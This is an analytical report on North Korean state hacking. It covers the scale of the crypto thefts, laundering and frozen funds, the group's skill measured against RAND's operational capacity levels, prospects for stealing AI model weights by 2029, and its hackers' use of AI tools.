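A theft total is the number of coins stolen multiplied by their price, so a change in price alone can change it a lot. The Block found that falling prices cut the value of Binance's reserves by about $13.4 billion in one day in late 2025, roughly twice what the hackers took a year later. DMM Bitcoin lost coins worth $308 million in May 2024. The same coins would have been worth $270 million when thieves robbed Binance, when the price of bitcoin was about $60,000.

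The size of the victim affects the total even more. Binance lost about 4.4% of its assets and WazirX lost 45%, yet the theft from Binance was about 27 times as large. Taking 4.4% of WazirX's assets would have yielded about $23 million. Exchanges are far larger than they were in 2017, so an intruder with the same skill can now steal far more. Binance may well be harder to break into than WazirX, but the amounts stolen do not measure how much harder.

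North Korea's share of all hacking losses avoids the problem of coin prices, since a rise in prices inflates everyone's thefts. TRM puts that share at 7% in 2020, 22% in 2022, 39% in 2024, 64% in 2025 and 85% so far in 2026. The share is better evidence of North Korea's lead over other thieves than the dollar totals, but it still depends heavily on single thefts. Without Bybit, the 2025 share drops to about a fifth, and without Binance, the 2026 share drops to about 44%.

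Averages mislead in the same way. *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (The Korea Times, 2026) cites Chainalysis for a rise in the average loss per suspected North Korean attack from $50.65 million in 2021 to $185.65 million in 2026. If TRM's total of $7.4 billion is about right, that average implies some 40 attacks. Excluding the Binance theft, the other 39 averaged about $26 million, half the 2021 figure. For the other attacks to have matched the 2021 average, with Chainalysis's 2026 average unchanged, North Korea would have had to steal more than $2.3 billion outside Binance in 2026, over twice what TRM found.

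Those 40 or so attacks are also evidence against the popular idea that North Korea is carrying out fewer but larger attacks. Chainalysis counted ten successful attacks in 2018, four in 2020 and seven in 2021, according to Packet Storm's *North Korean Hackers Stole Nearly 400 Million In Crypto Last Year* (2022). It counted 47 in 2024 and 74% fewer in 2025. If the 2026 estimate is right, the drop in 2025 lasted only one year. Chainalysis suggested that the hackers slowed down after Bybit to launder the money, and also that it might be seeing "only the most visible portion" of their work.

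North Korea may put less effort into theft when it has more income from other sources. After Kim Jong Un and Vladimir Putin signed a defence pact in June 2024, the average daily amount that Chainalysis attributed to North Korean thefts fell by about 54%, while other thieves' takings rose slightly. Chainalysis cautioned that the timing doesn't establish a link. Most of that year's big thefts came before July, and the drop would have disappeared if one or two of them had happened a few months later.

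### What North Korea keeps

Victims lose more than North Korea gains, and the biggest part of the gap is stolen money that gets frozen. How much issuers can freeze depends mainly on which coins the victim held. After the Binance theft, Tether froze about $1.57 billion and Circle about $800 million in their dollar tokens, and the amount that Binance's report lists as frozen or intercepted is 45% of the theft. Bitget lost mostly XRP and ether, and issuers froze only about $318,000 of the $388 million stolen. The KelpDAO hackers left ether worth about $75 million, roughly a quarter of the theft, on the Arbitrum network, where the Security Council used its emergency powers to freeze it. TRM's analysts found the hackers' mistake almost inexplicable.

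TRM wrote on 30 October that the Binance thieves still held $2.4 billion in assets that no issuer can freeze. Elliptic's figure three weeks later was nearly the same, so the $1 billion or more that was neither frozen nor in these wallets had probably gone by the first day, unless the two firms counted differently.

Laundering also costs money, and North Korea rarely does the whole job itself. According to TRM, Chinese intermediaries handle almost all of the later stages of TraderTraitor's laundering. Chainalysis describes a cycle of about 45 days. In the first five days, the launderers move the coins through lending and trading programs and through mixers, which pool many people's coins to hide their origin. Next they move them between blockchains and into exchanges, and from about the twentieth day they convert them to ordinary money through Chinese-language brokers and exchanges that don't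 check identities. More than 60% of the value moves in transfers of under $500,000, whereas other thieves mostly send $1 million or more at a time.

Laundering can be fast. Within a month of the Bybit theft, the launderers had converted 86% of the stolen ether into bitcoin, mostly through THORChain, a service for swapping coins between blockchains that does not block thieves. The Drift hackers converted the money into ether within hours but then left it alone, and TRM expected them to take months or years to sell it.

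The only published price for this laundering comes from an undercover investigation. In March 2025 the blockchain investigator ZachXBT posed as a customer of a Chinese network that he says laundered over $1 billion for the Lazarus Group. He gave it about $350,000 to move and accepted a 5% loss on each transaction, according to *A Chinese Network Laundered More Than $1 Billion* (Daodu, 2026). That is one customer's price, and he was paying partly to win the network's trust. A state with billions to move might get a discount, or might pay more because its coins are so widely watched.

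If each step costs 5%, then one step leaves the thieves 95% of their money, and five steps leave them 77%. A rough estimate of North Korea's net takings follows from this:

1. Start with TRM's $12.8 billion.
2. Take off the $2.85 billion frozen after the Binance theft, the $75 million frozen on Arbitrum and most of the $280 million that KuCoin recovered. That leaves a little under $10 billion.
3. Deduct between one and five laundering fees. That leaves roughly $7.5 billion to $9 billion.

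North Korea has so far been able to spend less than even this total. About $3.5 billion of it is the unfrozen part of the Binance theft, which the thieves had barely begun to cash out by late November. The Drift money may not have been cashed out yet either. Before fees, North Korea could have turned at most about $6 billion into cash over almost ten years.

Outsiders know least about the last discount, the one brokers take when they buy stolen coins. Chainalysis notes that a thief can hand over a private key, or sell coins to a broker for cash, without leaving any sign on the blockchain that the coins have changed owners. RUSI's *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (2026) warns that the proceeds can pass through organised crime, human couriers and cash, so investigators have to follow them into the ordinary financial system. Brokers will presumably demand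 a low price for coins that every exchange is looking for. If they pay 70 cents on the dollar, North Korea's gains are well below the estimate above, but nobody has published the actual price.

### What the money pays for

The thefts are large relative to North Korea's economy, but estimates of that economy's size are very uncertain. The Korea Times puts the Binance theft at 22% of the country's gross domestic product in 2025, which implies an economy of about $29 billion. Finance.ua puts the total stolen in 2026 at almost half the size of the economy, using a UN estimate of $16.45 billion for 2023. The Binance theft is about 12% of the $29 billion figure if only the unfrozen money is counted.

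Theft is also not North Korea's main source of foreign money. The Korea Times cites an estimate that the country has earned $22 billion since 2022 by supporting Russia's war in Ukraine. That is well above the total TRM says its hackers have stolen since 2017, even before any deductions from that total.

American and UN officials have said for years that stolen cryptocurrency helps pay for nuclear weapons and missiles. This is very plausible, because the state controls both the hackers and the weapons programs, and sanctions leave it few other ways to earn foreign currency. *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* calls the connection "direct", but it traces no particular theft to a particular purchase. Tracing firms lose track of the money when a broker exchanges it for cash. Even if stolen coins pay for fuel or food, the government can then spend other income on missiles. Adam Farrar of Bloomberg Economics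 thinks the money, together with closer ties to Moscow and Beijing, gives Kim Jong Un less reason to bargain over his nuclear program.

The evidence that stolen money funds the hacking program itself is thinner, with one good exception. TRM traced some of the money used to prepare the KelpDAO attack to an earlier TraderTraitor theft from the Turkish exchange BtcTurk, and some to a bitcoin wallet of Wu Huihui, a Chinese broker whom American prosecutors charged in 2023 with laundering for Lazarus. The proceeds of one theft therefore helped pay the running costs of another, such as blockchain fees, but this does not show that North Korea bought better tools or hired better people.

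The Drift operation suggests a more expensive investment. According to *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, the attackers spent six months on it, sent intermediaries with fake careers to cryptocurrency conferences and deposited millions of dollars to look like serious business partners. A poorer group could not easily have done this. But the source of those millions is unknown, and the intermediaries' work was closer to espionage than to programming.

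If Kim Heung-kwang is right that units may keep up to 30% of what they steal, the hackers could have far more money than they need. Thirty percent of the $3.5 billion that Binance's thieves can still move is about $1 billion, more than the $400 million to $800 million a year that RAND repeated as an estimate of the whole cyber budget. However, his account of recent bonuses is probably hearsay, and no one has published evidence of North Korea using stolen money to buy a zero-day or recruit foreign experts. The totals do show that a shortage of money is unlikely to be limiting the program now.

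## North Korea's demonstrated skills compared with those of top-tier states

North Korea can buy a zero-day, but it cannot quickly acquire agents inside telephone companies or decades of secret research. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines the five levels of operational capacity and scores 38 attack methods by how likely an operation at each level is to succeed with them. Comparing those scores with North Korea's public record shows which of its skills a good criminal gang would also have and which usually belong to strong states.

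### Ten skills on RAND's scale

A score of 1 means a single operation has at most a 20% chance of making the method work against an arbitrary target. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. RAND assumed that the target was an average tech company with only widely available defences. A method counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the model weights, even if the theft also requires other methods.

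The scores are rounded summaries of expert opinion. RAND's experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on wiretaps, physical entry, suppliers and human spies.

| Skill | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Has North Korea shown it in public? | Best example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 5 | 5 | 5 | yes, many times | fake job interviews with a Binance engineer, 2026 |
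| Using stolen credentials | 4 | 5 | 5 | yes | session cookies from DMM Bitcoin's supplier, 2024 |
| Tampering with a supplier's software | 4 | 5 | 5 | yes | 3CX's telephone software, 2023 |
| Single zero-days | 4 | 5 | 5 | yes | a flaw in the Chrome browser, 2022 |
| Placing its own people as employees | 1 | 3 | 5 | yes, mainly in remote jobs | IT workers behind nine thefts in 2024 |
| Zero-days at scale | 2 | 4 | 5 | no well-documented case | – |
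| Intercepting communications | 2 | 4 | 5 | only by infecting phones | spying on targets in South Korea |
| Reaching air-gapped networks | 2 | 2 | 4 | in part | the South Korean military's internal network, 2016 |
| Tampering with hardware | – | – | – | no well-documented case | – |
| Evading physical security abroad | 1 | 3 | 5 | no well-documented case | – |

Tampered hardware has no score of its own because RAND put it in the same category as software and services from suppliers.

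Almost all of North Korea's best-known thefts relied on social engineering, stolen credentials, tampered software or single zero-days. These methods all score 4 or 5 at OC3, so ten experienced professionals could probably manage any of them against an ordinary company.

### Software flaws and false employees

North Korea has better access to zero-days than it did in 2015, when one of its operators was trying to buy an exploit on a hacking forum. In March 2022 Google reported that two North Korean groups had exploited a Chrome flaw before Google fixed it that February. Their targets included news organisations and cryptocurrency firms. In August 2024 Microsoft reported that North Korean hackers were using another Chrome zero-day against the cryptocurrency industry. It is unclear whether they found these flaws or bought them. According to RAND, a zero-day sells for between $10,000 and $2.5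 million, which North Korea can easily afford.

A steady supply of zero-days is a much stronger sign of a top-tier state. RAND explains that defending against an attacker with fifty zero-days is very different from defending against one with two, because the attacker with fifty can defeat several layers of protection in turn. Chinese law requires researchers to tell the state about new flaws before they tell the company responsible, and the government reportedly uses some of these flaws for attacks. The United States relies more on buying from specialists. Uren (2025), discussing an Atlantic Council comparison of the two countries' systems, stresses that usable zero-days are difficult to find even for them.

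North Korea has no comparable community of independent researchers. It may have tried to compensate by stealing from foreign researchers. Google reported in January 2021 that North Korean hackers had befriended security researchers online, proposed joint work on software flaws and sent them infected files. RAND lists secret access to experts' discussions as one way to obtain zero-days at scale, but no public evidence shows that the campaign gave North Korea a steady supply of zero-days.

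North Korea most clearly exceeds what RAND expected of OC3 in its ability to place employees. RAND gave an OC3 operation at most a 20% chance of placing a candidate, yet North Koreans have taken remote jobs at companies in many countries. In an announcement of 13 October 2026, cited by The Straits Times, the FBI warned that these workers steal sensitive data as well as earning wages.

Persistence is part of the explanation. RAND scored single attempts, and noted that the chance of at least one success rises with repeated attempts. If each application had a 10% chance, twenty independent applications would produce at least one job about 88% of the time. The results have also been modest. The nine thefts that governments attributed to such workers in 2024 averaged about $2.6 million each. A spy agency that wants a particular person in a particular laboratory has a harder task than a state that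 will take any programming job.

### Wiretaps, isolated networks, hardware and buildings

The public record is much thinner for skills that require more than hacking from a distance. Lee, Kakara and Hacquebord (2026) write in *Nation-Aligned APTs in 2025*, a survey of state-backed hacking by the security company Trend Micro, that the North Korean group APT37 reportedly uses mobile malware to spy in South Korea. Such malware can expose a phone owner's conversations, but it has to reach each phone separately, while an intruder inside a telephone company may be able to watch many customers at once. The survey also describes a Chinese group, Earth Estries, that mainly targets telecommunications companies and government agencies and has expanded from Asia into South America and Africa.

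In 2016 hackers reached the South Korean military's internal network, which was supposed to be isolated from the internet, through a server connected to both. South Korea blamed the North, and a lawmaker later said the hackers had taken 235 gigabytes of documents, including wartime plans. The theft was a serious intelligence success, but it relied on the military's own mistake, so it is weaker evidence of skill than Stuxnet, which used at least four zero-days.

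North Korean hackers have also targeted nuclear institutions. DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, lists attacks on India's Kudankulam nuclear power plant in 2019 and South Korea's atomic energy institute in 2021. Kudankulam's operator said the malware infected a computer on an administrative network that had no link to the plant's critical systems. The attack therefore shows that the hackers were interested in a sensitive target, but not that they could cross an air gap.

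Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that tampering with hardware before it reaches a buyer required physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-term presence near the target. North Korea sells almost no electronics abroad, so it would have to compromise somebody else's factory or shipments. Simpler devices are available to anyone, such as a $180 USB cable mentioned by RAND that gives its owner full remote control of a computer, but somebody has to get into the building to plug it in.

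North Korea has agents who can operate abroad. The United States holds it responsible for killing Kim Jong Un's half-brother with a nerve agent at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017, which North Korea denies. The intermediaries in the Drift operation may be another example. Neither case involved getting past guards and locks to reach a computer, and there is no well-known public example of North Korea doing so.

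### How independent rankings place North Korea

Published rankings place North Korea anywhere from the bottom group to second in the world, mainly because they measure different things.

The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, gave the lowest assessment of North Korea. Its *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021) assessed 15 countries in seven categories, mainly qualitatively, and sorted them into three tiers. Only the United States was in the first, according to TelecomTV's *New report says China and Russia are not the cyber superpowers*. Journals of India's *Report on Cyber Capability by International Institute for Strategic Studies* lists seven countries in the second tier, including China, Russia, Israel and Britain. North Korea was in the third tier with Iran, Japan, India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam. These countries had strengths or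 potential strengths in some categories and significant weaknesses in others.

According to NK News, IISS described North Korea's offensive cyber operations as unsophisticated and thought a shortage of skilled hackers held them back. Experts told the outlet that this underestimated North Korea, and the thefts since then support them. But most of the IISS ranking was based on factors other than hacking skill. Breaking Defense quoted IISS's conclusion that Russia could join the top tier only by improving its own security and winning a larger share of the global digital market. A country with almost no digital economy could never do well on such a measure, however good its hackers were.

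The *National Cyber Power Index 2022* (2022), from Harvard's Belfer Center, ranked 30 countries on how well they used their cyber capabilities to pursue national goals. The United States, China and Russia were the top three overall. North Korea came 14th overall and first in the financial category, according to MeriTalk's *US Ranks Number 1 in New Cyber Power Report*. According to 10Guards' *The World's 30 Cyber Superpowers* (2022), the index combined 29 indicators drawn from public information, including data protection laws and participation in setting technical standards, which are weak measures of the ability to break into computers.

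North Korea's first place in the financial category is less impressive than it sounds, because the category measured how often governments or their hackers were caught stealing. SecureWorld explains that the index counted attacks for financial gain in public databases, and that only North Korea, China, Vietnam and Iran scored at all. Russia scored nothing because its government does not report raising money by hacking.

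The American security company CrowdStrike produced the ranking most favorable to North Korea. Its *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019) compared "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first infected computer to others on the same network. CrowdStrike averaged the times for 2018 intrusions that it could attribute to Russia, China, Iran, North Korea or criminal gangs. Russian hackers averaged 18 minutes and 49 seconds, according to The Washington Times (2019). North Korean hackers came second at 2 hours and 20 minutes, and Chinese hackers took 4 hours, according to FedTech's *Cyberattackers Can Cause Damage in the Blink of an Eye* (2019). Criminal gangs were last, at more than nine hours.

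CrowdStrike preferred this measure to counting zero-days because any government with money can buy a zero-day, while moving quickly through an unfamiliar network takes practised operators. The argument is good, and the result is evidence that North Korea had skilled operators by 2018. CrowdStrike also admitted that hackers who pick badly defended targets will look faster, but it expected such differences to even out over many industries and regions.

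There are stronger reasons for caution about the speed ranking. MIT Technology Review's *Russian hackers are eight times faster than Chinese and North Korean groups* reports that the data, now eight years old, came from about 30,000 attempted breaches of CrowdStrike's own customers and excluded American state hackers, so North Korea ranked second among four states and a group of criminals. Speed is also only one kind of skill. Spies who want to stay in a network for years may move slowly on purpose, and North Korea's own bank thieves waited about five months on average before stealing.

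Nobody has published a comparable ranking since, but several experts have given more recent opinions. The eleven governments of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team gave the highest assessment in October 2025, judging North Korea's whole program to be close to China's and Russia's in sophistication. In 2026, Lee and colleagues described North Korean groups as aggressive, diverse and skilled at attacking software developers, but expected both North Korea and Russia to fall behind on AI and rely on other countries' platforms. They thought China could keep pace with the West.

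Reuters asked two researchers about TraderTraitor after the Binance theft, and neither compared it with the American, Chinese or Russian agencies that break into governments. Michael Barnhart of DTEX called it North Korea's most capable group with a mainly financial focus. Rafe Pilling of Sophos said its members were "somewhat artists" at breaking into decentralised finance companies. Both statements fit the record well, but they are narrower than the headline The Straits Times gave the story, which put the hackers "among world's best".

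### Hidden operations and visible thefts

Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so North Korean spies may have carried out more skilled operations than anyone has reported. The Belfer Center listed North Korea, China, Israel and Iran among the countries it considered most likely to be hiding military or covert capabilities.

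The victim of a theft always finds out, because customers can't withdraw money from an emptied wallet, whereas a spy can copy a file and leave the original in place. Even Sky Mavis learned of the Ronin theft within six days. The stolen coins then move across a public ledger, where several companies compete to name the thief. Outsiders probably see nearly all of North Korea's biggest thefts but only a small part of what the strongest states' agencies achieve. News coverage could easily make North Korea seem ahead of countries whose best hackers are never reported on.

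Undiscovered operations could only raise estimates of North Korea's skill, since the thefts happened and investigators know roughly how. But the gap between North Korea and the strongest states is probably wider than the public record suggests. North Korea has used some of its most experienced hackers to steal money, which exposes their methods. The United States has no reason to rob exchanges, so its best work stays hidden unless somebody leaks it or makes a mistake.

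The Binance theft is some evidence against the idea that all North Korean units share a large stock of zero-days. The thieves took coins worth $6.34 billion by deceiving engineers. Even at RAND's top price of $2.5 million, a zero-day would have cost them about 0.04% of that, so a group with dozens available would have had strong reason to use one. But good attackers use the cheapest method that works, and the unit that steals money may not have access to flaws that the state reserves for spying.

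The best evidence on the other side is the eleven governments' judgment, because they had information that the public lacks. But their group exists to press for sanctions on North Korea, so they have a reason to describe the threat in strong terms. If they are right, North Korea's spying must be considerably better than in the published cases, most of which are fairly ordinary.

### What the program costs

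RAND took the usual estimate of North Korea's cyber budget, $400 million to $800 million a year, from a 2015 BBC report of an interview with the defector Kim Heung-kwang, who had left the country eleven years earlier. The range implies a military budget of about $4 billion, so its accuracy depends on that figure and on Kim's claim about the share that goes to hacking. The estimate also predates nearly all the cryptocurrency thefts.

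An OC5 operation can cost up to $1 billion, more than North Korea's estimated annual cyber budget. Spread over four years, that would be $250 million a year, or 31% to 63% of the budget, so North Korea could have paid for such an operation only by giving up much of its other hacking.

By the same estimate, North Korea could fund 40 to 80 OC4 operations a year at their maximum cost if it did nothing else, compared with more than 100 for each of the top cyber nations. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, not counting $2.6 billion for training.

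Dollar comparisons understate North Korea's strength in one respect. It pays its hackers far less than American agencies and contractors pay theirs, so a dollar buys much more of their time, but computers, servers and zero-days cost about the same everywhere. The thefts have also made the old estimate less relevant, since the $3.5 billion that the Binance thieves could still move would cover the top of its range for more than four years.

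Staff numbers have the same weakness. An OC5 operation needs 1,000 people, about an eighth of the 8,400 that South Korea estimates North Korea has. RAND also cites 2023 testimony by the FBI's director that implies China has more than 175,000 hackers, about 21 times North Korea's number. These totals probably count different kinds of workers, and a large staff does not supply the secret expertise that OC5 requires.

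RAND's budgets leave out an important advantage of the strongest states. RAND notes that a state that already owns tools, servers and access can launch another operation for much less than the full cost of developing them.

### Where North Korea's operations fall

Most North Korean operations whose methods have been published belong at OC2 or OC3. In 2025, according to Lee and colleagues, Kimsuky's hackers sent South Korean, American and Japanese targets compressed files containing shortcuts. Opening a shortcut started a script that sent details of the computer to a Dropbox account and downloaded more malware. The hackers quickly disabled the links to hide their traces. A related group, which normally spies on South Korea, sent similar files to the Russian foreign ministry under a name meaning "invitation". Other North Korean hackers planted malware in code packages for cryptocurrency developers.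 These attacks are persistent and often careful, but a small professional team could carry out any of them.

The mid-sized thefts fit OC3 well. To rob DMM Bitcoin, the hackers needed about two months from the first message to the transfer, one deceived employee at a supplier, and good knowledge of how the wallet software worked. The Ronin theft required more knowledge of the company's arrangements, but nothing in the public account suggests that it took a large staff.

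The largest operations reach at least the top of OC3 and probably the lower part of OC4. The Binance thieves worked for about five months, targeted many employees, had people play a whole fake company in interviews, and prepared a script for ten blockchains. Every individual method scores at least 4 at OC3, so the methods alone don't prove OC4. The case for OC4 is that the thieves combined them against a company that was probably much better defended than the average firm in RAND's scoring. Drift is a second candidate for OC4, if North Korea was responsible. The attackers deposited millions of dollars, more than the $1 million RAND allows for an OC3 operation, although they may have recovered the deposits.

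North Korea can therefore very likely mount some OC4 operations. It has the state protection that RAND's definition includes, since it doesn't hand over its hackers, but there is little public evidence that it can intercept foreign communications. It also doesn't seem to carry out OC4 operations nearly as often as the top countries do. TRM Labs counts about 100 thefts in nearly ten years, most of them far smaller than Drift. Spying operations would add to that total, but the known ones are mostly simpler than the big thefts.

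RAND's scores date from 2024 and may now overstate the skill of attackers who succeed with the harder methods, since AI may let a weaker group carry out an attack that would have pointed to OC4 then. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with people on hacking tasks and found that by April 2026 AI had made offensive skills much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. An earlier RAND study had found that AI assistance gave people no statistically significant advantage.

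No publicly known North Korean operation comes close to OC5. WannaCry depended on an exploit from the NSA, and the Binance thieves adapted a technique that security firms had already described. Leading states have done work that nobody else understood at the time. One of RAND's examples is Operation Triangulation, which used four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of Kaspersky employees. Another is a set of documents leaked in 2017, which showed that the CIA had zero-days for phones, routers, web browsers and all the main computer operating systems.

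RAND gives OC4 and OC5 the same score on 14 of its 38 methods, including social engineering, single zero-days and software supply chains. The gap is widest, at two points, on six methods. Three of these depend on influencing or inserting people: placing a candidate in a job, putting pressure on an organisation, and obtaining access that the organisation itself approves. The others are evading physical security, breaking in with weapons and reaching air-gapped networks. North Korea has practised one of the six widely, placing candidates, and has succeeded mostly in remote jobs where the employer never meets the applicant in person.

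## Whether North Korea could reach the top tier by 2028 or 2029

North Korea's best operations probably reach the lower part of OC4. To join the top tier by 2028 or 2029, it would have to gain in two or three years the access and secret knowledge that the strongest states built up over decades. It has the money but lacks most of the other things it would need. AI could give its hackers some of the missing skills sooner, and they might be able to steal from an AI company without reaching the top tier.

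### The years that matter

The SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, about when AI companies could come close to automating their own research, according to forecasts that Thiergart and colleagues cite. A model that can do research would be worth more to a rival government than one that answers customers' questions, because it could help build its own successors.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Thiergart and colleagues also cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has said AI may be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. Both companies benefit if investors believe these timelines, and independent forecasts range from 2027 to well after 2030. If the later forecasts are right, North Korea will have more time to improve and the companies will have more time to prepare.

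The task force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if they have already put up the right buildings and ordered the right hardware. Because this preparation has to start years before the threat arrives, companies have to judge now which attackers they will face in 2029.

### What AI companies can withstand today

Companies rarely say which attackers they can stop, perhaps because that would help attackers. In February 2024, Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, guessed in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. That would protect them against most opportunistic criminals, but not fully against a well-resourced gang, and not against a state operation of even moderate size. He thought commercial incentives might take some companies as far as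 SL4. RAND estimated that SL5 would need up to five years of research, and Ladish guessed that it would take about a third of an AI company's budget.

His guess may be too low for 2026. Anthropic's security team had already grown from two part-time staff in 2022 to a few dozen people, and he expected it to double again soon. But the people who do this work still treat protection against strong states as unfinished. Thiergart and colleagues put SL5 two or three years away in a standard they wrote with help from Anthropic's deputy head of information security and OpenAI's head of information security. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, concluded that AI companies face threats from states "that exceed what any single company can address alone". It ranks tamper-proof hardware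 for storing model weights among the ten most important jobs on its list, so such hardware evidently isn't in general use.

There is some evidence that the companies' ordinary defences work against criminals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days to get access to an unreleased Claude model. The criminal tried more than a dozen routes and failed, although an earlier attack on an AI vendor had produced working keys to several companies' models. Anthropic says the attacker never got into its own systems. The attacker was at about OC2 or OC3, so the case is little evidence of how the companies would do against a patient state.

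### Extending the trend in money

The theft totals grew by 30% to 55% a year depending on the starting point, so they can support widely different forecasts. The largest single theft is a simpler measure. It rose from about $0.62 billion at Ronin in March 2022 to $6.34 billion at Binance in October 2026, or about 66% a year. At that rate North Korea would steal about $29 billion in a single theft in October 2029, roughly the size of its whole economy in 2025. Very few companies hold that much cryptocurrency, though Binance held about five times as much before the 2026 theft.

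The main problem with this extrapolation, more than the risk of running out of victims, is that it measures money rather than skill. The Binance thieves could still move about $3.5 billion after the freezes, enough to pay for three OC5 operations at RAND's maximum budget. By that measure North Korea joined the top tier on the evening of 29 October 2026, although its hackers were no more skilled than they had been earlier that day.

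### Extending the trend in skills

Counting new skills comes closer to what RAND's scale measures. The table lists what each period added to the public record.

| Period | New in the public record |
|---|---|
| 2009 to 2014 | flooding websites, wiping disks, staying hidden in a company for months |
| 2015 to 2018 | altering a bank's payment records, forging approvals for cash machines |
| 2018 to 2021 | fake trading programs, live job interviews under false names |
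| 2022 to 2024 | zero-days in Chrome, tampering with a supplier's software, deceiving the people who approve transfers |
| 2025 and 2026 | altering a signing page for one customer only, misusing a company's AI tool, turning EIP-7702 against an exchange |

The list of skills grows steadily, but almost all of them belong to methods that RAND scored at 4 or 5 for an OC3 operation, so the list's growth is weak evidence that North Korea is on its way to the top tier. The hackers have mostly been learning how new kinds of victim work, first banks and then exchanges and their suppliers, and applying similar methods to them.

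In 17 years, North Korea has publicly shown only two of the six methods that best separate OC4 from OC5, and one of those only in part. At that pace, it would still lack the other four in 2029. But two cases are far too few to give a reliable rate, and the count leaves out any skill that North Korea has used only in undiscovered spying, so this is only a weak reason to doubt that it will reach OC5 by then.

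### Extending the trend in people

Staff numbers are easier to project because training takes years. Children the state chooses at 11 or 12 in 2026 will not start university until 2031 or 2032. Everyone who will leave a North Korean university for a hacking unit by 2029 is already in the system, so Kim Jong Un's July 2026 order to expand the RGB cannot add any recruits trained from childhood by then. At no more than 200 pupils a year, three years' intake would add at most 600 people to the 8,400 that South Korea counts, even if all became hackers.

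North Korea can move existing programmers into hacking much faster. Fortune reported that thousands of North Korean men trained in software development work from China, Russia and elsewhere, mostly by taking remote jobs under false names. CrowdStrike found that this operation doubled its attacks in 2025. But a remote web developer does not gain the secret expertise of an OC5 team in a few months, so retraining is more likely to add OC2 and OC3 operations.

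### Why money does not quickly buy access

The remaining input is access abroad, which North Korea can't easily buy. A state that wants to intercept communications needs access to some point on their route. The strongest states have large telephone and internet companies subject to their laws, cables that cross their territory, and allies that share what they collect. North Korea has almost none of these, and sanctions would make it very hard to buy a foreign telecommunications company.

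North Korea could instead break into foreign telephone companies, as the Chinese group Earth Estries does. It could buy the zero-days for the first break-ins, but its hackers would then have to learn each company's systems and stay unnoticed for years, and one discovery can close the way in. Ladish similarly argued that each use of a zero-day gives defenders a chance to find and fix the flaw, and if they do, the attacker has to spend millions on another.

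Tampering with hardware takes even longer to prepare. The attackers must learn what the target will buy, reach it in a factory or during shipping, change it in a way that inspectors miss, and get the stolen information out of the building. Thiergart and colleagues say that building security features into AI chips takes years, so AI companies have probably already chosen or begun to design some of the hardware they will use in 2028 and 2029. The researchers also want every link between two sites to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that an attacker who had tampered with one would still have to get past the other.

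Bribing someone is much faster because it doesn't take decades of preparation. North Korea could offer an AI company's engineer $100 million, about 3% of what the Binance thieves could still move. Most engineers would presumably refuse or report the offer, since they would risk a long prison sentence and would need a way to spend the money. The draft standard would require checks on staff that get stricter as their access increases, and would let nobody work alone in the most sensitive areas. It leaves open whether a private company can investigate its employees thoroughly enough without the government's help.

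Russia or China could share some of the access North Korea lacks, but there is no well-documented case of either doing so, and each would risk losing that access if North Korean hackers were careless with it.

### How North Korean hackers use AI

If AI could supply expertise that normally takes years to build, projections from past trends would be too low. North Korean hackers do use AI, and *Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, tracked a group he calls HexagonalRodent while working for the security company Expel. He has high confidence that the North Korean state sponsors the group and suspects that its members began as fake IT workers.

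The group offers jobs to cryptocurrency developers and sends them a programming test that contains malware. On some computers, merely opening the folder in a popular code editor was enough to run it. AI helped with most stages:

1. The group built websites for nonexistent companies with AI design tools and gave many of their invented executives AI-generated portraits.
2. AI wrote at least two of its new tools. Hutchins is sure of this because the hackers accidentally leaked some of their prompts.
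3. Before sending out the tests, the hackers asked American AI models to look for malware in them. Earlier targets had used AI to find the hidden code and had then exposed the false recruiters.

Hutchins found a misconfigured database that the group used to track its staff. It listed 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets from 2,726 infected computers. The wallets held up to $12 million when the hackers found them in the first three months of 2026, but the losses were probably smaller because devices that keep the keys offline protected many of them. The database contained 31 campaign numbers in six teams, so the group may have had as few as 31 operators.

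These results are impressive for the effort involved, but they don't point toward the top tier. Hutchins saw no attempt to move from a victim's computer into a company's network, and he judged the AI-written malware neither new nor very good at hiding. It worked because most private computers run no security software. On the few work computers it reached, the security products did not react immediately, probably because the malware looked like programs developers run every day. OpenAI told Expel that a small number of accounts had asked ChatGPT for help that legitimate programmers also need, and that it had found no "novel capabilities" in the exchanges.

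Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) also describes North Korean IT workers using AI to get and keep jobs, and a North Korean malware campaign that Anthropic disrupted automatically. According to Hutchins, Anthropic banned the accounts in the malware campaign before they had sent any prompts. The IT workers targeted Fortune 500 companies, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). Google found that a North Korean group it calls UNC2970 used its Gemini model to research jobs and salaries at defence and security companies before approaching their staff, according to OffSeq's *Google Reports State-Backed Hackers Using Gemini AI for Recon and Attack Support*.

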